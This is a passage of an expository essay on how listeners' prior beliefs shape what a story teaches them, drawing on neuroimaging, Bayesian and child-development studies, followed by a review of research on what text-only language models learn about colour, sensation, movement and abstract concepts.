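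For *Same Story, Different Story*, Yeshurun, Swanson, Simony and colleagues (2017) played listeners an adapted version of J. D. Salinger's "Pretty Mouth and Green My Eyes" that lasts less than 12 minutes. Arthur has come home from a party without his wife, Joanie, and rings his friend Lee late at night to ask if he has seen her. A woman is lying on the bed beside Lee, and Salinger doesn't make it clear whether she is Joanie. The researchers told 20 listeners in a short introduction that Lee and Joanie had been having an affair for over a year. They told another 20 that Arthur was paranoid, Joanie was faithful, and the woman was Lee's girlfriend, Rose.

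Both groups followed the story equally well, each scoring about 94 per cent on factual questions, such as what the woman was doing when the phone rang. But when the researchers asked why Lee didn't want Arthur to come over, the affair group tended to answer that Arthur would find his wife there, while the paranoia group tended to answer that Lee was desperate to sleep. On questions of this kind, 81 per cent of the affair group's answers and 74 per cent of the paranoia group's matched their introduction. In Kintsch's terms, the two groups had much the same textbase but different situation models.

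While people listened, a scanner tracked changes in their blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. Activity in the auditory cortex, which handles sound, did not differ systematically between the groups. It did differ in many other regions, including several that people use when they think about what others believe and feel. A computer program could often tell which introduction a person had heard from the activity at a single point in these regions. It was right between 66 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the point, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had picked the points by comparing the same 40 people.

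Five raters went through the story in 179 short pieces and judged how differently the two groups would understand what the characters believed, felt and intended. In many of the regions, brain activity differed more between the groups during pieces where the raters expected bigger differences about beliefs or feelings, though the correlations were modest, at 0.34 or less. Expected differences about intentions did not predict differences in brain activity in any region.

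The researchers in that experiment imposed the interpretations, but Nguyen, Vanderwal and Hasson (2019), in *Shared understanding of narratives is correlated with shared neural responses*, let people form their own. Thirty-six people watched a seven-minute animation in which simple shapes act out a story about a child's dreams, and then described it in their own words. The more alike two people's descriptions were, the more alike their brain activity had been in several of the same regions. Another 18 people heard someone tell the story instead of watching the film. In some regions, viewers who had understood the story in the same way as these listeners also had similar brain activity to them. Seeing a story and being told it can therefore have partly the same effect on the brain, at least when the pictures are abstract enough to need interpreting.

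### Hearing it again after the twist

When a study compares different people, they may also differ in other ways. Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn (2026), in *Narrative "twist" shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features*, instead compared the same people across two hearings of a story. Thirty-six adults heard it twice in a row. In the story, a pushy shop assistant called Lucy is trying to help Steve, a grumpy customer who is shopping for a dress. About halfway through, listeners learn that Steve is struggling to survive an apocalypse and that Lucy is a robot working against him. When Lucy remarks early on that Steve is skinny, listeners take it as small talk the first time, but the second time they realise that he is starving.

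Listeners should therefore understand the part before the twist differently on the second hearing, but the part after it in much the same way. Brain activity followed this pattern, changing more between hearings for the first part than for the second. The difference was clearest in regions that combine information over long stretches of time, while the primary auditory cortex showed no significant change. The average difference across the brain was small, about 0.01 on a scale where 0 means the two patterns of activity are identical and 1 means they are unrelated.

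The changes in brain activity don't seem to come simply from hearing a story a second time. Boredom, for example, should grow as the story goes on and produce larger changes in the later part, but the changes were larger in the earlier part. Sava-Segal and colleagues also looked at recordings of people who had listened repeatedly to a story with no twist, and found hardly any regions where activity became more consistent as the story went on. Finally, they picked five moments before the twist that most listeners said they had reinterpreted, and compared each with a nearby moment of the same length. Activity changed more at the reinterpreted moments, mainly in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain.

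Together these experiments make it unlikely that people invent their interpretations only when someone questions them. But researchers can tell very little from the scans about what anybody learned. Yeshurun and colleagues knew what their two groups disagreed about because they had written the introductions and asked questions afterwards. The brain activity alone would have shown only that the groups differed. It would not have shown which introduction was true to the story, because listeners who share an interpretation have similar brain activity whether it is right or wrong. To find out whether a listener has gained knowledge, researchers have to ask her what she now expects, or watch what she does, and compare it with the facts.

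Listeners whose brain activity differs can still reach the same conclusion. The cook and the nurse may picture the cousin's evening quite differently, yet both avoid red mushrooms. A listener can also understand a story without changing her mind. Richter and Singer (2017) point out that readers often fail to revise what they think even when they should.

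## How do a listener's existing beliefs decide what a story changes?

Listeners who understand a story in the same way can still change their minds by different amounts. Suppose four women hear the forager's story about his cousin. One explanation is that the red mushroom belongs to a poisonous species. Another is that the species is harmless and the cousin's two mushrooms had gone bad. A forager who knew they had gone bad would probably say so, or not bother to warn anyone. Say he would tell this story with probability 0.4 if the species is poisonous and 0.05 if those two were spoiled. The story is then eight times likelier if the species is poisonous, and the rule that combined advice and experience in the video games becomes a single multiplication:

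odds after the story = odds before the story × 8

Ann has never picked mushrooms and thinks this one is as likely to be poisonous as not. Her odds go from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89.

Beth's family has eaten red-capped mushrooms for years, and she thinks this is one of them. She puts the chance that it is poisonous at 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. After the story her odds are 8 to 19, a probability of 0.30. She still thinks the mushroom is probably safe, but she is no more stubborn than Ann, because the story multiplied both women's odds by eight.

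Carol also starts at 0.5, but she believes the forager tells every stranger this story to keep them off his patch. If he would tell it with probability 0.4 either way, she multiplies her odds by 1 and stays at 0.5.

Dora does not know that mushrooms come in species, so she cannot consider the claim that this species is poisonous. She can only consider whether mushrooms in general make people ill, and she decides they do. She leaves the red one alone, but she also throws out the button mushrooms in her fridge.

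Suppose a stranger from another village, who has never met the forager, tells all four about a neighbour who fell ill after eating the same kind of mushroom. This story is also eight times as likely if the species is poisonous as if it is not, and Carol has no reason to distrust the stranger.

| Listener | Before | After one story | After two | What limited the first story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
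| Ann | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.98 | Only the strength of the evidence |
| Beth | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.77 | Her low prior |
| Carol | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 | Her distrust of the forager |
| Dora | No view about the species | Avoids all mushrooms | Avoids them with more conviction | Her lack of a concept |

More stories from independent people would bring Ann and Beth close to agreement. Carol would learn nothing from hearing the forager again. Until somebody explains to Dora what a species is, each new story will make her surer of the wrong conclusion. A teller who sees only that a listener is unconvinced, or has drawn an odd lesson, cannot know which of these problems to solve.

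### Which belief has to go?

The forager's story conflicts with what Beth believes about her family's mushrooms only if the forager is honest, his mushroom is the kind her family eats, the cousin fell ill from the mushroom and not from drink, and cooking makes no difference. Beth can reject any one of these assumptions and still accept the others.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine made this point about knowledge in general in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already argued that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on other theories and on assumptions about the instruments. Quine extended this to all of a person's beliefs, which he compared to a web that touches experience only at its edges. When something unexpected happens, the person can infer that some belief in the web is wrong, but not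 which one. People usually change a belief near the edge, such as what kind of mushroom is in the basket, because changing one near the centre, such as a belief about arithmetic, would force them to change many others.

Beth's behavior depends on which belief she revises. If she decides the forager is a liar, she will ignore his next warning. If she decides she has confused two red mushrooms, she will check her basket. If she decides cooking makes the mushroom safe, her family will keep eating it but she will stop nibbling it raw. All three revisions make her beliefs consistent again, but they are not equally reasonable, since she may have much better evidence that the forager is honest than that she can tell red mushrooms apart. She can also explain away a story in more ways than she could explain away her own illness. If she had eaten the mushroom and fallen ill, she could blame the milk,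 but she could not conclude that someone had made up the illness.

### Moving apart on the same evidence

The same story can move two listeners' beliefs in opposite directions. Carol, for example, might think the forager tells this story mainly about mushrooms he wants for himself. She might then put the probability that he tells it at 0.4 if the mushroom is good to eat and 0.1 if it is poisonous. His warning would lower her probability that the mushroom is poisonous from 0.5 to 0.2, while it raises Ann's to 0.89.

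*Belief polarisation* occurs when people who already disagree see the same evidence and each becomes more confident. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue that this effect, which many psychologists have treated as a failure of reasoning, can follow from Bayes' rule. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at a chess game that Smith and Jones have left unfinished, and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

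Two people who agree on how probable the evidence is under each claim must shift their beliefs in the same direction, whatever their priors, as Ann and Beth did. For their beliefs to move apart, they must also disagree about something else that affects the evidence, such as who is playing white. Jern and colleagues worked out which arrangements of three variables allow this. When they chose the probabilities at random, between 5 and 12 per cent of cases in those arrangements produced polarisation.

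Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson. People with strong and weak Christian beliefs read a story in which church leaders had covered up new evidence against the claim that Jesus was the son of God. The less religious readers became less certain of their religious beliefs, and the more religious became more certain. Batson suspected that the believers were overcompensating for a threat. But a believer might expect that if Jesus is the son of God, his followers will often have their faith challenged, and she could take the story as one of those challenges. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, a believer's confidence rises from 0.82 to 0.87 and a sceptic's falls from 0.18 to 0.14.

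Jern and colleagues do not claim that Batson's readers reasoned this way. Many reactions can be made to look reasonable by choosing what people privately assume, so the explanation is only a possibility until an experiment controls those assumptions. They tried to do this with 417 people online. A patient had one of four invented diseases, which belonged to two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants said which class they thought was more likely and how sure they were, then saw two test results that could not both be right.

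In one version, one test pointed to a common disease in the class participants already favoured, and the other to a rare disease in the other class. A good reasoner would dismiss the rare result and become more confident. In a control version, the tests named only the two classes and should have cancelled out. When researchers also asked people which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent became more certain in the first version and 22 per cent in the control. Without that question, the most common reaction in the first version was to become less certain. Responses therefore shifted in the direction the theory predicts, but many people did not follow it.

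In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) points out a limit to such explanations. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's opinion today must match her best estimate of what she will rationally think later. If she expects a month of reading to raise her confidence from 0.82 to 0.87, it should already be 0.87. Two people can still drift apart under these assumptions, but they cannot predict which way they will drift, as people often can in practice. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions and argues that even predictable polarisation can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, that is, when it is not obvious what a reasonable person should conclude from it.

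### Children who hear that the earth is round

Almost all children are told that the earth is round, though the ground looks flat to them. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, studied how children reconcile what they are told with what they see. They interviewed 60 children at a school in Urbana, Illinois, 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades, with average ages of about 7, 10 and 11. They asked open questions, such as what shape the earth is and where a person would end up after walking for many days in a straight line, and had the children draw the earth and the people on it.

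*Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle* (1994) attributes the answers to children's early beliefs that the ground is flat and that things fall unless something holds them up. The table shows how many children had each picture of the earth, counted from *Constraints on Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), which is based on the same 60 children.

| Where people live, according to the child | Children | What the child did with the early beliefs |
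|---|---|---|
| All around the outside of a ball | 23 | Gave up flat ground |
| On flat ground deep inside a hollow ball | 12 | Kept flat ground, but let the earth itself float |
| On a flat earth, with a second, round earth up in the sky | 8 | Kept both |
| On the flat top and bottom of a squashed ball | 4 | Kept flat ground where people live |
| On a flat disc or rectangle | 2 | Kept both and left out the ball |
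| No clear picture | 11 | |

Quine's point applies here too, since children who heard much the same sentence reconciled it with the flat ground in different ways. Agan and Sneider (2004) report in *Learning About the Earth's Shape and Gravity* that the share who pictured a ball with people all around it rose from 15 per cent in first grade to 60 per cent in fifth.

A child's picture of the earth also affected how she understood later lessons. None of the children who put people on a flat earth formed a model of day and night in which the earth moves. Most of them said that something covers the sun or that the sun goes down to the ground. "The earth turns" makes little sense to a child who thinks the ground goes all the way down.

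Other researchers think many of these strange ideas about the earth came from the interviews themselves. Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, gave the questions to 44 professional astronomers and astronomy students in France. More than 40 per cent of their answers about the earth counted as unscientific. For example, 24 of them described the earth as a flattened ball, which is slightly more accurate than the answer scored as scientific, and 17 said "ground" when asked what is below the earth. Even when the researchers counted only each participant's most scientific answers, they could classify just 18 of 42 as having a scientific model.

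The anthropologist Tim Ingold describes how such confusion arises in conversation. A girl, Darcy, says that the earth is round. When the interviewer uses "earth" to mean the ground, she agrees that it is not round, then insists again that it is. Her answers seem contradictory because she uses one word for the planet and another for what she stands on. When Schoultz and two colleagues (2001) put a globe on the table before asking anything, nearly all of the 25 Swedish children they interviewed described a ball with people living all over it.

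The critics have shown that the test is poor and that the 1992 figures probably overstate how many children held a strange model, but not that no child did. The astronomers' muddled answers put them in the "mixed" category. None was classified as believing in a hollow earth or two earths, whereas 20 of the 60 children were. Easier questions can also hide a misunderstanding. Agan and Sneider mention an experiment in which 86 per cent of children said that the earth is shaped like a ball, but nearly half also said that a person could fall off its edge. In another, a child who had said that the earth is round then explained that it is a round, flat island, and that Columbus proved it by sailing all the way around. The wording of a question does not easily explain that answer. The child had heard a true story about Columbus, or at least a familiar one, and had interpreted it to fit a belief that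 the earth is flat.

### Why tellers stop too soon

The teacher who told the Columbus story presumably thought it was clear. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses *inferential distance* to mean the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and what the speaker wants her to understand. His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist who has learned how often simple theories succeeded finds this a strong argument, but a listener without that background finds it only mildly interesting, and the biologist seems oddly excited about it. The biologist in turn concludes that this listener is stupid.

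The more steps there are between a listener and the teller, the less likely she is to follow his story. If she has an 80 per cent chance of following each step, she has a 33 per cent chance of following five in a row (0.8⁵). The forager is one step from Ann and at least two from Dora, who needs to know about species before she can understand his warning as he intends it.

Yudkowsky suggests that people expect short distances because their ancestors lived in bands of at most 200, where everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to say where it was, but never had to explain what an oasis is. This guess is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence for it. A simpler explanation is that people find it hard to imagine not knowing something they know, which psychologists and economists call the *curse of knowledge*.

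The best-known demonstration is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford. She asked some people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and others to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to name about half of them, but the listeners named 3 out of 120. A tapper hears the tune in her head as she taps and cannot easily ignore it, while the listener hears only knocks.

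Newton's tappers could find out that they had failed, but in *Double Illusion of Transparency*, Yudkowsky describes a mistake that hides the failure. He had been telling people online that Bayes' theorem was the secret of the universe, and one enthusiastic follower repeated this to others. When the two talked in private, the follower kept confusing the probability that a yellow fruit is a banana with the probability that a banana is yellow. Yudkowsky had heard his own words repeated and taken that as proof that he had been understood. This is one anecdote, but it fits the child who says that the earth is round. Such mistakes would show up if someone asked the child what would happen to a person who kept walking, or asked Dora whether she would eat a mushroom from the grocer's.

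### Advice that threatens something

Some advice fails even though it is only one short step from what the listener already knows. In *Subskills of "Listening to Wisdom"*, the blogger Raemon describes a graduate student who hears "pace yourself, or you'll burn out". She takes this to mean she might be tired and unproductive for a week, so she carries on and burns out. Raemon gives two reasons why such hard-won advice often fails. The required change of mind may be so large that the listener keeps stopping partway, thinking she has understood. Or the advice may threaten a belief that is "psychologically load-bearing", meaning she depends on it to cope or to think well of herself.

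His example of the second reason comes from his workshops, where people try to solve hard physics puzzles without having studied physics. Some insist that the puzzles are impossible and spend more effort defending this than looking for a solution. Raemon suspects they believe that a good person works hard at anything possible, so if the puzzle were possible, they would have to do something exhausting or feel guilty. Telling them "you can do it" makes this worse. He would rather point out that a person can admit something is possible and still decide not to do it.

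Bayes' rule doesn't take into account what a listener would like to be true, so such a wish would be a further cause besides the ones that separated Ann, Beth, Carol and Dora. But its effect is hard to distinguish from theirs by observation. The graduate student may be protecting her idea of herself as tireless, or she may never have known anyone who burned out and have interpreted the word from her own experience of being tired. Batson also thought people were defending themselves against a threat, and Jern and colleagues showed that his results did not prove it. One could test Raemon's explanation by removing the threat without adding any evidence. For instance, one could assure workshop participants that nobody will ask them to attempt the puzzle, and see whether they then judge it less impossible.

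Raemon lists about 15 skills that the teller and listener need between them, including noticing which beliefs one depends on and grieving for those one has to give up. He says the idea is "not very battle tested". His main trial was a two-hour conversation about what people learn from practising a competitive game, and he considers the trial a partial success. He also warns that dropping a belief too quickly can harm a person who relies on it.

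### What helps?

There is some evidence that clearer wording helps children give scientific answers. Nobes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with six- and seven-year-olds in which the interviewer first asked some of the children to imagine looking at the earth from a spaceship. With this and other clearer wording, children gave an average of 3.25 scientific answers to four questions, compared with 1.93 for children who heard the original version. The experiment tested questions, not lessons, but a teacher who says "the earth is round" faces the same ambiguity and could also ask children to imagine the view from a spaceship.

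Clear explanation alone has been less effective. Agan and Sneider review a 1976 experiment in which 26 second-graders went through a carefully designed lesson with a globe, slides and a taped narration. Afterwards they understood the earth's shape and gravity no better than 26 children who had not had the lesson. The designers then revised the lesson to address the mistakes children make, chiefly by stressing that there is space all around the earth and that gravity pulls towards its centre. In the class they interviewed before and after the new lesson, about half of the children improved, mostly by one level on a five-level scale.

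Sneider and Ohadi (1998), in *Unraveling Students' Misconceptions about the Earth's Shape and Gravity*, tested a longer programme in which 539 pupils in 18 classrooms argued about their own ideas, watched the sky and handled models. The pupils' understanding improved significantly, especially in the fourth and fifth grades. However, the main experiment compared the same pupils before and after the programme, so some of the gain may come from taking the same test twice. It also did not separate the effect of the discussion from the effects of the models and sky-watching.

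Adding the missing steps to a text helps readers who know little about its subject, but not always those who know more. In 1996 Danielle McNamara, Walter Kintsch and colleagues gave school pupils different versions of a text about heart disease. The fullest version spelled out how each sentence related to the next and how each part related to the topic, while the sparsest left readers to work this out. Pupils who knew little about the subject did better with the full version. Those who knew a lot did better with the sparse one on questions that required them to make inferences or solve problems. The researchers suggested that the gaps made knowledgeable readers think, whereas beginners didn't know enough to fill them. Researchers on teaching have since found similar reversals with worked examples and diagrams, and call this the *expertise reversal effect*.

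A writer therefore cannot make one text ideal for every reader, and when she has to choose between readers, it matters how much harm a poor fit would do. A guide to red mushrooms written for experts may lead a beginner to eat a poisonous one, which is worse than an expert perhaps learning a little less than she could have from a beginner's guide.

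## What can a machine learn about the physical world from text?

A beginner with a mushroom guide has at least seen something like a mushroom. A language model trained only on text has never seen, touched or eaten anything, so everything it has learned about mushrooms comes from sentences people wrote. People born blind also learn about colour from other people's words, but they can connect new words to what they have touched, heard and done.

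*Grounding* is the connection between words and perception, action or the things the words refer to. Some researchers argue that a system without grounding cannot learn what words mean. Whether or not they are right, experiments can test how much such a system learns about smells, colours and movements.

### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Looking up one string of unfamiliar characters would only lead to more of them. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher the dictionary, because she knows what people tend to talk about, but a learner with no language and no experience would never get from the characters to their meanings. Harnad proposed grounding a basic set of words in the senses. A learner who can recognize horses and stripes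 by sight can attach words to them, and can then learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never been on land, taps the cable and becomes good at predicting how each of them replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of them, a woman, in the other's place. It manages small talk, but when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they took to be the link between words and what a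 speaker uses them to communicate.

The bear example has turned out to be the weakest part of the argument. Bender and Koller tried the plea for help on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies, but current models give sensible advice about bears. Those models were trained on thousands of accounts of bear attacks, while the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from. A defender of the argument can point to this difference, but it suggests that the octopus failed because it had too little text, rather than because text can never be enough.

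Researchers have not settled whether a model trained only on text can understand meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that such a model could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Structure and reference

One reply to Bender and Koller is that meaning depends less on contact with things than they assume. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. This is plausible for "prime number" or "justice", which nobody can point at, and text is full of relations between concepts.

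Text can imply facts about the physical world that none of its sentences state. Suppose a book gives only the straight-line distances between towns, including 30 kilometres from Ayton to Beeby, 40 from Beeby to Corley and 50 from Ayton to Corley. A reader can work out that the lines from Beeby to the other two towns meet at a right angle, because 30² + 40² = 50². With enough distances, she could draw a map of the whole country. She would not know which way was north or whether her map was a mirror image, but if somebody showed her where three of the towns were (not all in a line), she could place all the others.

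If language models learn this way, text should give them much of the structure of the world, and a small amount of perception should be enough to connect that structure to real things.

Another reply is that words can refer to things a speaker has never met. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, the name would refer to nobody. A language model also gets its words from that community, so perhaps its words refer as Luke's do. Mandelkern and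 Linzen do not claim to have shown that a model belongs to the community in the required sense.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that the linguistic community does not fully determine what a sentence means. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the speaker's intention settles which. They think language models have no such intentions, so a model's sentence has no definite meaning. A critic could answer that a model that goes on to write about wings and rabies has shown which bat it was writing about, but the two sides dispute whether this amounts to an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a chatbot, much as Stella's pupils learned about evolution from her even though she did not believe in it.

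Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words can refer to things in the world. Even if they are right, this shows very little about what the model knows. They borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who pointed out that a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when she says "elm". So a speaker can refer to a thing without being able to recognise or describe it. Researchers have to test a model to find out what it has learned about elms.

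### How much do you experience a flower by smelling?

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. Thousands of people had already rated the words on a total of 18 scales for two earlier projects, and the models received the same instructions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

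The researchers checked whether each model's ratings agreed with an individual person's ratings as well as a second person's did. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no sign that the model did worse than the second person.

| Kind of scale | Example | Model did as well as a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | How exciting or calming is the word? | 16 of 28 cases |
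| Sensory | How much do you experience a flower by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | How much do you experience a flower by moving your torso? | 2 of 20 |

The models did worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on making the movements. Both explanations fit what Ryle and Collins found about skills, which people can often perform better than they can explain.

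The standard is not very demanding, because individual raters differ so much that a model that always gave the average rating would agree with most people better than they agree with each other. The models are also several generations old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4, the strongest of the four, accounted for all six of the sensory and motor successes, so the pattern was already weakening in that model.

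Xu and colleagues also looked at where the image-trained models improved on the text-only ones, using people's ratings to measure how closely each scale was related to vision. How easy a thing is to imagine, for example, is closely related to vision, and taste is hardly related at all. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on the scales related to vision, and the strength of that relation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between scales. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and the companies have published few details, so that training may not explain all of the improvement.

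A later experiment gives more reason for caution. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images as well as text. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated at −0.08 with people's own ratings, no better than guessing.

The researchers then trained the model further on human ratings and tested it on 1,572 words. They compared which words the model and people treated as similar across all the scales, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. When the researchers presented the training material as questions and answers instead, the model's ratings hardly improved.

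The ratings came from people who had smelled flowers and used their hands, so the further training was another told account, though more exact than most. It removed much of the gap without giving the model any experience. But the model had mainly learned how to give ratings. If it had learned more about what they describe, it would presumably have gained more from the questions and answers.

### What comes to mind when you hear "justice"

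People don't usually rate a word on a scale when they think about it, so Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 language models a freer task. In one experiment, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave the example "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun".

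The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and verbal associations. For each category, they checked whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model, then averaged the four correlations. A second experiment used different categories and words. In a third, the models rated nouns on scales such as colour, emotion and morality.

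| Task | Best model's agreement with people | Agreement between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 235 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 scales | 0.76 | 0.87 |

On the ratings, the best model scored about 0.1 below the human figure, and larger models did better. On the lists, the gap was nearly 0.6, and larger models were not reliably closer. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 0.26 and 0.30 on the first list, below some much smaller models. The models also resembled each other more than they resembled people.

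The two tasks give different results because only the rating task names the dimension. There, the model just has to judge how strongly a word such as "justice" is connected with emotion. In the listing task, the score depends on whether the model brings up emotion unprompted for the same words as people do. For "justice", a person might think of the relief of being treated fairly, while a model might write "law" and "fairness", which are accurate but count as a different kind of answer. About a third of people's answers were feelings or other inner states and a quarter were verbal associations, compared with 16 and 40 per cent for Qwen3-8B, one of the models closest to people.

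The rating question specifies which knowledge the model should use, much as hearing the topic beforehand helped Bransford and Johnson's listeners. Chlapanis and colleagues also found patterns of internal activity in two small models that followed people's ratings of emotion, sensation and social life. When they strengthened the pattern for inner states, the share of such answers rose by about nine percentage points. So the models had the information but made little use of it when they listed properties freely.

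Several possible explanations failed to account for the gap. The two tasks used different sets of nouns, but on the 93 words they shared, models still reached 78 per cent of the human figure for ratings and 32 per cent for lists. People in the first experiment responded to German words, which the models saw in translation, but the second experiment produced nearly the same gap. Combining answers from all 21 models to imitate a varied group of people gave only 0.39.

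Some of the gap may come from the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Two models scored 0.41 and 0.45 without this training, compared with 0.37 and 0.36 for their assistant versions on the same prompt. Training a model to give informative answers may also teach it not to answer "sun" when someone says "sympathy".

Chlapanis and colleagues compared two text-only models with versions that could also process images. The image versions scored lower, by 0.02 and 0.10, and were also worse at the ratings. This is evidence against the view that simply adding images makes a model's concepts more human, but it is weak evidence, because it comes from only two pairs of small models and the versions may differ in other ways. Images may also be poorly suited to closing this gap, since the models most often leave out feelings.

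Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that language models ground abstract concepts differently from people. The models' lists do differ from people's, but lack of experience is only one possible cause. Giving the same task to people born blind, or to people who have never felt a particular emotion, would help show how much experience changes such lists.

### Colours and pictures learned from words

Besides studying the ratings and lists a model writes, researchers can examine the vectors it uses to represent words and check whether colours that look alike to people have similar vectors. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that text-only models capture some of the layout of colours in human perception. GPT-4 also estimates fairly well how colourful objects are, which supports the same conclusion.

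Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found a weak resemblance between the colour vectors of six models and a standard map on which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored between 0 and 0.2. The resemblance was strongest in the middle layers and mostly disappeared towards the output, where a model chooses its next word. The layout of colours was more alike between languages, with scores between 0.15 and 0.7. A simple program could still use the vectors from the best layers to classify colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy. So the models had learned which colour is which much better than exactly how similar colours look.

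The test was harsh in one respect, because some of the descriptions were colour names that internet users had invented, such as "sand love" and "drinking water". A person given only the name could not place those colours precisely either. The models were also small, with two to nine billion parameters.

Models seem to have more perceptual structure than they normally use. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) found that telling a text-only model to "see" or "hear" made its vectors more like those of systems trained on images or sound.

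Text-only models can predict some judgements that people make about pictures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used data from people who had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. A language model given only descriptions of the objects made the same choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for older word vectors and 33 per cent for guessing.

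In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as models trained on text and on images improve, they converge on the same representation of the world. To test it, they took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. If four of those ten captions belong to the ten similar pictures, the score is 0.4. Random guessing would score about 0.01.

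Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this test is too easy. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. In a collection of millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, and the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. One pair of models' score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. The two kinds of model agreed about broad categories, but neither stronger language models nor fuller captions made them agree about details.

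*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) defends part of the hypothesis. With careful captions, more capable language models matched vision models better, and the best scores passed 0.3. Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, reach about 0.5. The match improved with a language model's general knowledge but not with its mathematical ability, which makes sense if the models share knowledge about the world rather than general ability. However, this study also used collections of 1,024 pictures, so its result is compatible with Koepke's. Better language models seem to divide up the world more as vision models do, but the fine detail still differs.

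This is because a sentence leaves out most of the visual detail, as in Jacob's comparison of seeing a cup with hearing about one. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the mismatch comes from the data and will not disappear as models grow. They connect it to failures of *vision-language models*, which handle both images and text, on tasks people find simple. Models whose visual and verbal parts matched better made fewer of these mistakes.

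### Seeing skills from code and mathematics

The map example suggested that a reader who has learned the structure of a country needs only a few fixed points to use that knowledge. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained many language models on different mixtures of text, connected each to a vision system with fairly little training on images, and asked the combined systems questions about pictures. Since the image training was the same, differences in the answers had to come from the text.

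Adding code, mathematics and scientific writing kept improving the results until they made up about three quarters of the text. A small amount of text describing how things look also helped, but more added little. The best mixture in the main search, with about 60 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual description, averaged 32.7 per cent on the picture tests. The worst averaged 30.7 per cent, so the choice among these mixtures made only a modest difference.

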